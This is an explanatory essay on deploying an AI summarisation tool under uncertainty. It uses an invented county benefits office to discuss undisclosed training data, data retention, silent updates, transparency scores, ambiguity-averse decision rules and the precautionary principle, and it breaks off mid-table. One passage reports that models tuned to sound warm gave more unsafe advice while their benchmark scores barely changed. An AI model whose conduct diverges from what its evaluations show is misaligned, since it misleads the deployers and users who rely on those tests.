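# Deciding to deploy an AI system when key facts about it are unknowable

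## What a buyer cannot find out about an AI system

Most organisations that use AI buy a system from a vendor, which has often built it around a model trained by another company, the developer. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, cites Census Bureau figures in which the share of US companies with 250 or more employees that use AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% by August. Organisations that decide to use such a system, called deployers, commonly do so without some of the facts that bear on whether they should. The vendor or the developer may have those facts, or nobody may. Regulators and public buyers have long faced the same problem with drugs and other products, and they have three standard responses: they hold back as a precaution, make the developer prove its case, or approve the product on conditions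 and keep monitoring it.

In an invented example, caseworkers at a county benefits office decide claims for disability and housing support. One claimant's file can run to hundreds of pages of medical letters, bank statements and old decisions. A vendor offers the office an AI assistant that condenses each file into a page, using a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text how to produce more text. Caseworkers would save hours every week and claimants would wait less. But on a bad day a caseworker will read only the summary, and a claimant can lose rent money because of something it left out. So the office asks the vendor what data the developer trained the model on, whether the vendor keeps the files that the office sends, and when the model will change, but it gets no usable answer to any of these questions.

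### Three missing facts

Training data is the material a model learns from, including web pages, books, licensed archives, conversations with earlier users, and text that other models generated. It affects which details the model picks out of a document and how it phrases them, so bias is the obvious worry for the benefits office.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested models on almost exactly this task. The study took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made a gender-swapped copy of each, and had several models summarise both versions. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a later article on the experiment, points out that only the pronouns and gendered words differed, so any gap between two summaries had to come from the person's apparent sex. Google's Gemma played down women's needs more often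 than men's. In one case, the summary of the male version kept the plain language about cognitive decline and fracture risk, while the summary of the female version described the same facts as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender difference on any measure.

*Sex and gender in digital mental health* attributes the contrast to one model's training choices. That seems likely, though Rickman compared what the models wrote, not how Google and Meta had trained them, and both models date from 2024. The important point for the office is that two well-known models of the same generation behaved differently on the same files. If a vendor will not name the model inside its product, the office cannot look up which kind it is buying.

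Training data also creates legal risk, because developers have trained on books and articles without permission. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scoring of what AI companies publish about themselves, that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion and that pending lawsuits give developers a reason to keep quiet about their training data. For an office that only summarises its own files, the risk is probably small and indirect (a developer that loses in court might have to withdraw the model). The risk is greater for a deployer that publishes what the model writes.

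Retention means what a vendor keeps of the data a customer sends, for how long, and what it uses it for. The harm is loss of confidentiality. A claimant's file may hold a psychiatric diagnosis, or the address of someone hiding from a violent partner, and every copy outside the office's own systems is another that a thief can steal or a court can demand. If the vendor or the developer also trains on the files, fragments may appear in answers to other customers, and deleting the original file will not prevent this. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and others do not explain whether or how the company removes a person's data from its training corpus on request. A county's contract could include stronger terms than these public policies, but the office would have to know to ask for them, and would then largely have to trust the vendor to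 keep to them.

The timing of the next change matters because the office will have tested the version before it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as an undisclosed change to a deployed system that materially alters how it behaves for users. A company can make such a change without altering the model itself or the product name. It can rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives before each request, adjust a safety filter, or route some requests to a different model. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over nineteen months. It documented those releases, but a customer who never read the release notes would have seen no change in the name.

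The benefits office might confirm in the spring that summaries always keep appeal deadlines, only for the summaries to start omitting them in October, when nobody is checking any more. The office could not rely on the published safety tests either. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine developers that sell access to their own models lets an outsider verify that the model now answering requests is the one in the company's evaluation report.

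### How much developers disclose

The office is fictional, but many real buyers are in its position. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the fullest measurement of how common the problem is. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other companies build products.) For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues drew up 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question about whether a company makes a particular fact public. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including how the company numbers and retires versions, and 36 concern what happens after release, including retention.

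The team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports on themselves, and the team compiled reports on six more from public documents, using an AI agent to help search. Two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then contest their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

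The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest score, 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data. The average company earned 15% of the points for disclosing the data's size, languages, subject matter and availability to outsiders, and eight of the 13 earned none. Scores were nearly as low for disclosing how much people use a model and for what (25%), the computing power used to build it (26%) and its effects after release (29%). Only IBM named the sources of data it had licensed. Six companies, including Amazon and Meta, published no protocol for versioning their models. The benefits office was asking for roughly this information when it asked about changes.

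The average score fell by 17 points in a year, from 58 in 2024, but this does not show that transparency fell by that much, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators between editions. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new, 36 are reworked from old ones, and nine are unchanged. Some of the reworked indicators are stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities in terms as vague as "text generation".

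The set of companies also changed. Four joined in 2025 with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14, and without them the average would have been about 49. According to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team approached agreed to write their own reports, down from 74% the year before, and reports the team had to compile itself scored about half as high as those the companies wrote.

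Some of the decline is real, though. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower, and some companies stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training corpus in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process) but not in 2025. Amazon told the 2024 team that it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to migrate. For its newer Nova models, it said it does not publicly disclose a versioning protocol.

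Stanford CRFM lists no 2026 edition, so the scores describe the companies' flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which both companies have since replaced. *MÖVE* (2026), a more recent benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scores 39 models from 13 providers on 21 documentation questions based on the EU's AI Act. The mean was 26.9 points out of 42, or 64%, with a range from 18 to 38. This isn't directly comparable with the 41 out of 100, because *MÖVE* scores each model separately, so a provider with several well-documented small models counts several times. Its ten best-documented models also all have weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that anyone can download. The developers of the top scorer, the Swiss model Apertus 70B, designed it with the AI Act in mind.

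Both measures also cover only published information, and a customer may learn more in private. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high in the 2025 index as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions because they take on some of a model's risks. A county office is also a business customer, though not a large one.

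### Four ways of not knowing

"The vendor has not told us" can describe four quite different situations, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes the vendor knows and will not say. Companies have respectable reasons for this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, name three for keeping training data private: protecting intellectual property, keeping a competitive advantage and improving the model's security. Google gave the transparency index a concrete version of the security argument, that an attacker who knows a model's data sources could plant material in them. But Bengio and colleagues add that nondisclosure can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data, and an outsider sees the same blank either way. (Whether a buyer should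 treat a blank on a vendor's fact sheet as bad news is a separate question.)

IBM earned every point available for training data and computing, so full disclosure is at least possible for a commercial developer. This may not hold for the largest developers, because IBM's model cost about $10 million to build and a rival would gain less from learning how it was made than from learning how theirs were. If a developer withholds a fact, the office can make disclosure a condition of purchase, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, or buy from someone else. A legislature can also require the developer to disclose it.

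In other cases the vendor does not know, because it bought the model from another company, so pressing it harder achieves nothing. Several companies may be involved, since a vendor may rent a developer's model through a hosting company that makes its own changes. Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of seven such hosts, Together AI, published how far it had compressed each model by rounding its numbers, which can affect the model's answers. Developers have the same problem with their own suppliers. A company that trains on rented machines needs the cloud provider's figures to report its energy use, so Wan and colleagues awarded the point for energy use to any developer that admitted the gap and named who held the information. The benefits office likewise has to find out who holds the fact, then ask them directly or require the vendor to get the answer in writing.

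Some facts are unknown because nobody has measured them, such as whether this assistant plays down women's needs in this county's files, or how it handles a scanned letter in Vietnamese. The answers cannot be inferred from general test scores. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores barely changed. The office is well placed to run the missing tests because it has the files. Other facts cannot be measured yet. Researchers often cannot trace why a model produced a particular output, so if the assistant leaves out a hospital admission, the vendor and the developer may both be unable to explain why.

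A buyer may struggle to tell whether a company has not measured something or has measured it and withheld the result. None of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Such overlap can inflate test scores, just as seeing an exam paper in advance can inflate a student's grade. A company earns the index's point for this only if it both measures the overlap and publishes it, so a company with a zero may have failed to do either.

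Finally, some facts are not yet settled. The developer may not have trained next year's model or decided when to retire this one. Neither disclosure nor testing can help, because there is nothing yet to find out. The vendor can instead commit to giving notice before any change, letting the office stay on the old version for a fixed time, and letting it end the contract if the new version fails the office's tests.

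Only the unsettled facts, and for now some of the unmeasurable ones, are strictly unknowable. The rest are unknowable only in the sense that the office cannot learn them at a price it can afford before it has to decide. The distinction matters because a vendor that is withholding a fact would be glad for the office to think nobody could know it. A single question can also involve all four situations. On data retention, for example, the vendor knows what its own servers keep but may not know what the developer's servers keep. Perhaps nobody has tested whether a later model would repeat passages from the files, and no one can say what the policy will be if another company buys the vendor.

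### Two deciders

The developer decides whether to release the model, and the deployer decides whether to adopt a product built on it. Saeri and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hospital that uses a vision model to diagnose skin cancer and a retailer that uses the same model to inspect returned goods. The hospital may harm patients if the model is less accurate on darker skin, and the retailer may lose money to fraudsters who learn how to fool it. Both control how they use the model but not how the developer trained it.

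The developer has the training data and the internal test results, but it has to decide on behalf of users it will never meet. IBM and Writer, two of the most transparent companies in the index, reported that they lack information from their customers about how much those customers use the models and for what. The benefits office knows its claimants, its languages, its deadlines and the harm a wrong summary can do, but very little about the model. A release reaches everyone at once, and a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Adopting a model involves one office, which can usually stop using it, though some claimants may have lost money by then.

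Both deciders face what Bengio and colleagues, writing about governments, call the "evidence dilemma". Acting on thin evidence can commit them to a poor choice, but waiting for better evidence has its own drawbacks. The benefits office must either adopt a tool that may mistreat some claimants or leave all of them in the queue while it waits.

### Risk, ambiguity and complete ignorance

How hard the choice is depends on what the decider can learn about the odds from the evidence. Under risk, the decider knows the probability of each outcome. The benefits office faces risk when it budgets for returned post, because it knows from years of records what share of its letters come back undelivered, and next year's share will be about the same.

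Under ambiguity, the evidence gives at best a range of probabilities. The office's worry about bias is an example. The office knows that summaries from one 2024 model played down women's needs and that those from another did not, but it does not know which of the two models, if either, resembles the one inside the assistant. The chance that the assistant's summaries will understate women's needs could be close to zero or considerable. The office could write down 50%, but that number would reflect its indecision rather than any actual frequency. Some decision theorists think it should settle on a single number anyway, while others think it should use a decision rule that takes the whole range into account.

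Buyers can learn less from experience elsewhere than they might hope. Many AI risks have not yet materialised, as Saeri and colleagues note, so there are no base rates for them, and the systems change so quickly that past incidents predict future harm poorly. Buyers can't learn much from other deployers either, since 32% of the world's 100 largest companies do not publicly acknowledge any AI risk.

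Complete ignorance is the extreme case, in which the evidence rules out no probability. Suppose the vendor plans to switch in three years to a model from a developer it has not yet chosen, and the office wants to know how likely that model is to misread handwritten doctors' notes. The office has hardly any grounds for preferring an estimate of 1% to one of 60%. Pure cases like this are rare because a decision-maker nearly always knows something. Most of what the office does not know about the assistant it could buy today falls under ambiguity. If the vendor froze the version and the office tested it on a large sample of its own files, much of that ambiguity would become ordinary risk, at least until the next update.

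## How to choose when the odds cannot be stated

The dispute over whether someone facing ambiguity should settle on a single probability goes back to two thought experiments about coloured balls.

### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms*, asked readers to imagine two urns, each holding 100 balls. The first has 50 red balls and 50 black. The second also has only red and black balls, but the player doesn't know how many of each, and the number of red balls could be anything from 0 to 100. The player chooses an urn, draws a ball without looking, and wins $100 if it is red.

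Most people choose the urn with the known mix, and most choose it again when the prize goes to black instead. Within either urn, they would be equally happy to bet on red or black.

No probability of drawing red from the unknown urn fits both choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when red wins must think that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown one. If they also prefer the known urn when black wins, they must think the same of black. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%.

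A second version uses a single urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Bet A pays $100 on red and bet B pays $100 on black. Most people prefer A. Bet C pays $100 on red or yellow and bet D pays $100 on black or yellow. Most people prefer D. Preferring A to B implies that red is more probable than black, or P(red) > P(black). Preferring D to C implies that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality.

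The bets were a challenge to the statistician Leonard Savage, who had proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms acts as if they had given every event a single probability and were maximising an average based on those probabilities. The axiom at issue is the sure-thing principle: if two options pay the same amount in some event, that amount should not affect which option is better. A and B both pay nothing on yellow. C and D are the same two bets except that both pay $100 on yellow, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

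Ellsberg put the bets to colleagues as hypothetical questions and let them reconsider their answers. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu followed the axioms. Others, including Savage, broke the axioms and stood by their choices after studying the contradiction.

This was not a controlled experiment, and the strength of the effect is open to doubt. According to Ellsberg, many people would still choose the known urn if it held 49 winning balls and 51 losing ones. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the odds at which people became indifferent between the known and unknown bets. They found that ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds, was only a secondary phenomenon.

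Whether people have a good reason to choose this way matters more to the office than how many do. Ellsberg thought they did, since people consider how far they can trust their information about a prize's likelihood, as well as the likelihood itself and the size of the prize. They used the odds they knew and distrusted the rest. They could not have chosen by the worst outcome alone, or by any other rule that looks only at payoffs, because every one of these bets pays $0 at worst and $100 at best.

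### Choosing for the benefits office

Suppose the office can use the assistant on all its files, run a limited pilot, or decline. For simplicity, suppose the only unknown is whether the vendor deletes each file after the summary is done or keeps and reuses it. The invented payoffs below, in thousands of dollars a year, combine the staff time saved with the cost of any leaks, legal claims and harm to claimants.

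| Option | Vendor deletes the files | Vendor keeps and reuses them |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | 100 | −300 |
| Limited pilot | 40 | −40 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

The office puts the chance of the bad case between 0.05 and 0.40, based on what it knows about similar vendors. If it had to give one number, it would say 0.15.

The next table applies five rules to these figures. In the formulas, u(a, s) is the payoff of option a in situation s, p(s) is the probability of that situation, and C is the set of probabilities that the evidence allows.

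| Rule | Score of option a | Full use | Pilot | Decline | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at 0.15 | Σ p(s) · u(a, s) | 40 | 28 | 0 | Full use |
| Maximin | lowest u(a, s) over all s | −300 | −40 | 0 | Decline |
| Maxmin expected utility | lowest Σ p(s) · u(a, s) over all p in C | −60 | 8 | 0 | Pilot |
| Hurwicz, with α = 0.6 | α · (highest u) + (1 − α) · (lowest u) | −60 | 8 | 0 | Pilot |
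| Minimax regret (lowest score wins) | largest gap, over all s, between the best payoff in s and u(a, s) | 300 | 60 | 100 | Pilot |

So the office could defend any of the three options without changing a single payoff.

Savage's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the decider values an outcome. Here dollars stand in for utility, so the office treats a loss of $300,000 as exactly three times as bad as a loss of $100,000. The office multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results, so full use scores 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 300 = 40. If p is the chance of the bad case, full use is worth 100 − 400p and the pilot is worth 40 − 80p, so full use beats the pilot only when p is below 0.1875. The best guess of 0.15 favors full use, but at 0.20 the pilot would win by 24 to 20, and the office would struggle to explain why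 it believes 0.15 and not 0.20.

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for cases where the decider has no probabilities, ranks each option by its worst payoff. Declining to deploy ranks first because nothing can go wrong with it. It would still rank first if the chance of the bad case were one in a million, and almost any useful tool has some possible outcome worse than doing nothing. As Ellsberg objected, a decider who relies on this rule alone ignores any evidence about the odds.

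Gilboa and Schmeidler kept the probabilities but used the whole range in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (working paper 1986, published 1989). Under their rule, the office finds each option's lowest expected value across the probabilities that the evidence allows, then chooses the option for which this value is highest. Full use and the pilot both have their lowest expected value at a probability of 0.40, where full use is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60 and the pilot is worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 40 = 8. The rule is equivalent to expected utility when the range is a single number and to maximin when the range runs from 0 to 1.

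The rule also fits the choices in the one-urn version of Ellsberg's puzzle. Bet A has an expected value of $33 whatever the urn contains, while B is worth nothing if there are no black balls. D is always worth $67, but C could be worth as little as $33.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a decision-maker follows this rule exactly when their choices satisfy a list of axioms, much as Savage had done for expected utility. One axiom is a weaker version of the condition that Ellsberg's subjects violated. It requires a decision-maker who prefers one option to another to keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportions, with the same certain outcome, but does not require this when what is mixed in is uncertain. They also added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.

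The unknown urn shows the reasoning behind that last axiom. A bet on red and a bet on black are equally attractive, and their odds are equally unclear. But a player who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back has exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever is in the urn, so mixing the two bets removes the ambiguity. The benefits office cannot hedge this way, because it cannot take the other side of the bet and profit if the vendor keeps the files.

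The theorem does not determine the range of probabilities, and the office's choice depends only on the range's upper limit, not on its lower limit of 0.05. An upper limit between 0.1875 and 0.5 leads to the pilot, and a higher one leads to declining. An official who dislikes the assistant could therefore block it by arguing that the range should reach 0.6, a claim that is hard to disprove. The vendor could win full adoption only with evidence that the chance of the bad case is below 0.1875.

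The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs. The weight on the best payoff, α, reflects how optimistic the decider is. The office would decline if α were below 0.5, run the pilot between 0.5 and 0.8125, and adopt fully above that. Because there are only two situations, and one is worse for both the pilot and full adoption, α has the same place in the calculation as the probability of the good case, so an α of 0.6 gives the same scores as a 0.40 chance of the bad case. Unlike that probability, though, α describes the office's temperament, so no evidence about the vendor would change it.

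Minimax regret, another of Savage's proposals, scores each option by its regret, which is how far its payoff falls short of the best the office could have had if it had known the facts. If the vendor deletes the files, the regret is 100 for declining and 60 for running only a pilot. If the vendor keeps them, the regret is 300 for full use and 40 for the pilot. The rule picks the pilot because its largest regret, 60, is the lowest of the three. One advantage over maximin is that the rule counts a missed benefit as a loss, so it takes into account claimants who wait longer than they needed to.

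The weakness of minimax regret is that its answer depends on which other options are available. Suppose the vendor adds a package in which the assistant decides claims by itself, worth 400 in the good case and −900 in the bad. The office would never buy this package, which has the largest regret of all the options. But it raises the best possible payoff in the good case from 100 to 400, so the pilot's largest regret rises to 360 while that of full use stays at 300. Under this rule, the office should now adopt the assistant fully, so a salesperson could influence the decision by adding a package the office would never buy.

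Ellsberg suggested a compromise between expected utility and maxmin expected utility. Each option's score is ρ times its value at the best guess, plus (1 − ρ) times its lowest value across the range, where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures confidence in the best guess. Full use then scores 100ρ − 60 and the pilot scores 20ρ + 8, so the office should adopt fully only if ρ is above 0.85. This rule probably describes the office's state of mind better than the others do, because the office has some reason to guess 0.15 but little confidence in that guess. However, two reasonable officials with the same evidence could disagree about ρ, and there is no obvious way to settle the disagreement.

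The smooth ambiguity model (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) also avoids judging everything by the worst probability. The decider gives a weight μ(p) to each possible probability p, works out the option's expected utility under each, applies a curve φ that makes shortfalls count for more than equal gains, and takes the weighted average: Σ μ(p) · φ(expected utility under p). Across the office's range of probabilities, the value of full use runs from 80 down to −60, and that of the pilot only from 36 to 8. A decider who dislikes this variation enough will choose the pilot. However, the model requires the office to state how likely it thinks each probability is, which may be no easier than picking a single probability.

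Ellsberg pointed out that cautious rules of this kind are also biased towards familiar practice, because people believe they know its risks. That belief can be wrong. The payoff table gives declining a score of 0 in both columns, as if the results of the present system were known, but the office may never have measured how often a tired caseworker misses a line in a file of several hundred pages.

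### What an audit is worth

The office could also pay someone to find out what the vendor does with the files before it signs. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decider learns a fact first. For perfect information, it is the expected payoff of choosing after learning the truth, minus the expected payoff of the best choice made without it:

Σ p(s) · (best payoff in s) − (highest Σ p(s) · u(a, s) over all options a)

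With the best guess of 0.15 and an auditor who is never wrong, the audit has a 0.85 chance of clearing the vendor. If it does, the office adopts fully and gains 100. Otherwise the office declines and gets 0. Its expected payoff with the audit is 0.85 × 100 = 85. Without the audit, the best it can do is 40. The difference is 45, so the office should be willing to pay up to $45,000 for an answer that holds for a year.

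Since the office does not trust its estimate of 0.15, it should repeat the calculation across the range. At 0.05 the audit is worth only $15,000, because the office would probably be right to adopt anyway. The value peaks at $56,250 when the chance of the bad case is 0.1875, where full use and the pilot look equally good, and it is still $52,000 at 0.40. Officials who cannot agree on a best guess can therefore still agree to buy the audit if it costs less than $15,000 and to reject it if it costs more than $56,250, because those choices are right at every probability the office takes seriously.

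An office that follows maxmin expected utility would pay more for an audit than one that acts on a probability of 0.15. Without an audit, the highest minimum expected value it can get is 8, from the pilot. With a perfect audit, its minimum expected value is 0.6 × 100 = 60, so the audit is worth up to 60 − 8 = 52.

Real audits can be wrong. Suppose the probability that files are reused is 0.15, and the auditor misses reuse one time in five but never raises a false alarm. The office then has a 0.03 chance of adopting the assistant because of a wrong report and losing 300. This lowers the expected payoff with the audit from 85 to 76, and the audit's value from 45 to 36. An inquiry that cannot change the decision is worth nothing to an office that maximises expected utility. For example, if a certification scheme could move the estimate only to 0.10 or 0.18, full use would still have the highest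 expected payoff in both cases.

The payoffs leave out anything that the office might learn from running a pilot, which is one of the main arguments for conditional approval.

### Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

Bayesians hold that a rational decision-maker assigns a single probability to every event and revises it by a fixed formula, Bayes' rule, as evidence comes in. On this view, the people who stood by their choices in Ellsberg's bets were mistaken, and so is an office that uses maxmin expected utility. Al-Najjar and Weinstein make this case at length in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), a working paper later published as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009).

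Suppose the one-urn bets have a second step. A player picks red or black, and wins $100 if the ball is either yellow or the color she picked. Before the draw she prefers black, because that amounts to bet D, which she prefers to C. Someone then draws the ball, tells her that it is not yellow, and lets her choose again between red and black. If she updates every probability in her range, the chance of red now lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. Judging each by its worst case, she switches to red. She knew before the draw that she might hear this news and that it would make her abandon her plan.

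Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that every way of handling the switch is embarrassing. A player who does not foresee it can lose money for certain. She will pay a small fee to get D when C is free, then switch to C and end up with C minus the fee. A player who does foresee it will prefer not to hear whether the ball is yellow. By maxmin expected utility, D is worth $67 to her and C only $33, so she would pay up to $33 to avoid free information. They think that a statistician who refuses to look at the data should feel uneasy about the method that led to the refusal.

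She could instead commit to her original plan, but then money she has already spent will affect how she bets. Suppose the prize on yellow is optional. If it costs $30, she buys it and bets on black. If it costs $40, she doesn't buy it and bets on red. Once she knows that the ball is not yellow, the two situations differ only in whether she has spent $30 that she can't get back, yet she bets on black in one and red in the other.

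With the payoffs above, the benefits office can ignore this problem. Neither use of the assistant does better in the bad case than in the good one, so 0.40 is the worst probability for every plan the office could make, before or after an audit. An office that follows maxmin expected utility will therefore act like a Bayesian who believes 0.40, and it will never pay to avoid an audit of known reliability. The problem can arise only when options have different worst cases, as red and black do. An office comparing two products, each strong where the other is weak, could face it.

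Defenders of ambiguity aversion have proposed repairs, such as discarding any probabilities that would make the player change her plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that the conclusions she drew from the same news would then depend on what she had planned. *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, a response to their critique, argues that many of their main arguments do not apply to more recent models. It also treats Ellsberg's urns as too narrow a test of whether sensible people would want to take ambiguity into account.

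Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, question whether consistency is enough for rationality. Someone who is certain that smoking is harmless, and whose mind no evidence can change, may satisfy all of Savage's axioms. They also imagine a university talk called "Cydophines and Abordites". A passer-by who does not know either word has no grounds for assigning a particular probability, such as 72.3%, to the claim that all cydophines are abordites. Defaulting to 50% does not help much, because the passer-by would then have to decide whether the claim that all semi-cydophines are abordites also has a probability of 50%.

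Gilboa and colleagues give an example closer to the office's position, in which a health official must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard schedule for newborn babies. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but can itself cause deaths, and nobody knows either rate. Some babies will probably die whatever the official decides, and their parents will want to know why. Gilboa and colleagues say it would not be rational to pick a probability arbitrarily and act on it. They conclude that there may be no perfectly rational choice here, only a trade-off between being consistent and having reasons for one's beliefs.

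They describe two usual ways to choose. The official can keep to a default unless there is good reason to leave it, an idea clearly related to the precautionary principle, or can use a cautious rule such as maxmin expected utility. They admit that defaults provide an excuse for a bias towards the status quo, and that the cautious rule violates the sure-thing principle, which they find very appealing.

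Bayesians think a decider can act on a probability without having evidence for it. In the strict version of their view, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein trace to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, the office's 0.15 is its own judgement, and there is no true probability to compare it with. An office that cannot choose between 0.15 and 0.20 should think harder and then choose. Gilboa and colleagues do require evidence for a probability. They argue that Savage's axioms, on which Bayesians rely, need not bind a decider who has little evidence, and they would give up either the sure-thing principle or the requirement that a decider be able to rank every pair of options.

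Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), who defend the Bayesian side, accept in *Rejoinder* that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one. This is a serious gap for a public body, which has to give reasons to claimants and to its own auditors. The office can partly address this by publishing the threshold instead of a guess at the probability. For example, it can say that "full use is better only if the chance of reuse is below about 19%". Others can check and dispute that statement, and it does not commit the office to a probability.

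The two sides may also agree more about vendors than about urns. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people avoid the urn whose contents are unknown out of a habit that serves them well elsewhere. Outside a laboratory, a person who offers a bet often knows more than the person who takes it, or can shift the odds, as the seller of a used car can. Caution is a good strategy against such an opponent, and a Bayesian can recommend it without new axioms.

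The vendor is more like the car seller than the urn, because it knows what its own servers keep and may be able to change its policy after the office has signed. A Bayesian who took this into account might well start above 0.15, and an increase of less than four percentage points would make the pilot the better choice, though how much a refusal to answer should add to the estimate is a separate question. The dispute matters more in practice when nobody knows the answer, as with the assistant's error rate on letters in a language that no one has tested. The office then has no better-informed opponent to guard against, so the Bayesian case for extra caution disappears, but the case made by Gilboa and colleagues remains.

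## The precautionary case for holding back

Gilboa and colleagues accepted that a health official with little evidence could keep to a default until there was good reason to leave it. The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to work out when keeping to a default is justified. For an organisation considering an AI system, the default is usually to carry on without it.

The precautionary principle is a family of rules. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2015) found no universally accepted definition, and the three versions below require quite different things.

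### Three versions of the principle

Governments adopted the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* at a UN conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The principle doesn't rule out other reasons for inaction, so a government that does nothing because every available measure costs too much has not broken it.

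The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), drafted at a meeting in Wisconsin, goes much further. It requires action even when the possible harm is not serious, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is the most detailed of the three, partly because the Commission wanted to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism. Decision-makers must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and evaluate the science as completely as they can. The principle applies only if they still cannot determine how large the risk is. Any action they then take must be proportionate and regularly reviewed, among other requirements. A total ban is sometimes the only possible response, but they should look for less restrictive ones. Funding research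 or warning the public also counts as acting on the principle.

Each version combines a harm that people fear, the knowledge they need before they act, and a remedy.

| Version | Harm feared | Knowledge required | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | No postponing of cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty |
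| *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if cause and effect are not fully established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| European Commission | Effects that may breach the level of protection a society has chosen | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Anything from research to a ban, if it is proportional, non-discriminatory, consistent with similar measures, justified by costs and benefits, and open to review |

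The drafters were thinking of health and the environment, so the benefits office would be borrowing their reasoning rather than obeying a rule. Under the Rio wording, the office could not dismiss its worry about retention just because nobody had proved that the vendor keeps the files. Under the Wingspread wording, the vendor would have to prove that it deletes the files, which is an unusually strong demand. According to EPRS, most experts think the principle does not require bans or a reversed burden of proof, and the European Commission would shift the burden only case by case, except in fields such as medicines, where the law already shifts it.

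The Commission's version would require the most work from the office. The office would have to name the harm, such as a thief stealing a retained file and finding the address of someone in hiding. It would also have to learn what it could from the contract and the privacy policy, and consider less burdensome protections, such as removing names and addresses before sending anything. An unanswered question would not be enough by itself. Not knowing what is in the training data, for example, would be a reason for precaution only if the office could explain what harm it feared from the data, such as summaries that play down women's needs.

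The review test matters here too. The Commission would keep a precautionary measure in place until better evidence arrives, rather than until a set date, which works badly if nobody has to produce the evidence. A world trade agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which the Commission takes as a model, addresses this by requiring a country that acts on insufficient evidence to seek the missing information. An office that declines the assistant and then stops asking about retention has done the easy part, taking the precaution, without seeking the information needed to review it.

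### When refusing is the best choice

An office that declines the assistant now can still adopt it next year, but it cannot get back ten thousand files once it has sent them out. The invented payoffs used earlier (100 or −300 for full use and 40 or −40 for a pilot, in thousands of dollars a year) show how much this can matter. Suppose a new law will force the vendor to reveal in a year whether it deletes the files. In the second year, the office will use the assistant fully if the vendor deletes them and not at all otherwise.

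The next table gives the expected payoff over both years at a 0.40 chance of reuse, the top of the office's range. In one column, the damage stops when the office stops using the assistant. In the other, files the vendor already holds cause as much damage in the second year as in the first.

| First-year choice | Damage stops | Damage continues |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | 0 | −120 |
| Pilot | 68 | 52 |
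| Decline | 60 | 60 |

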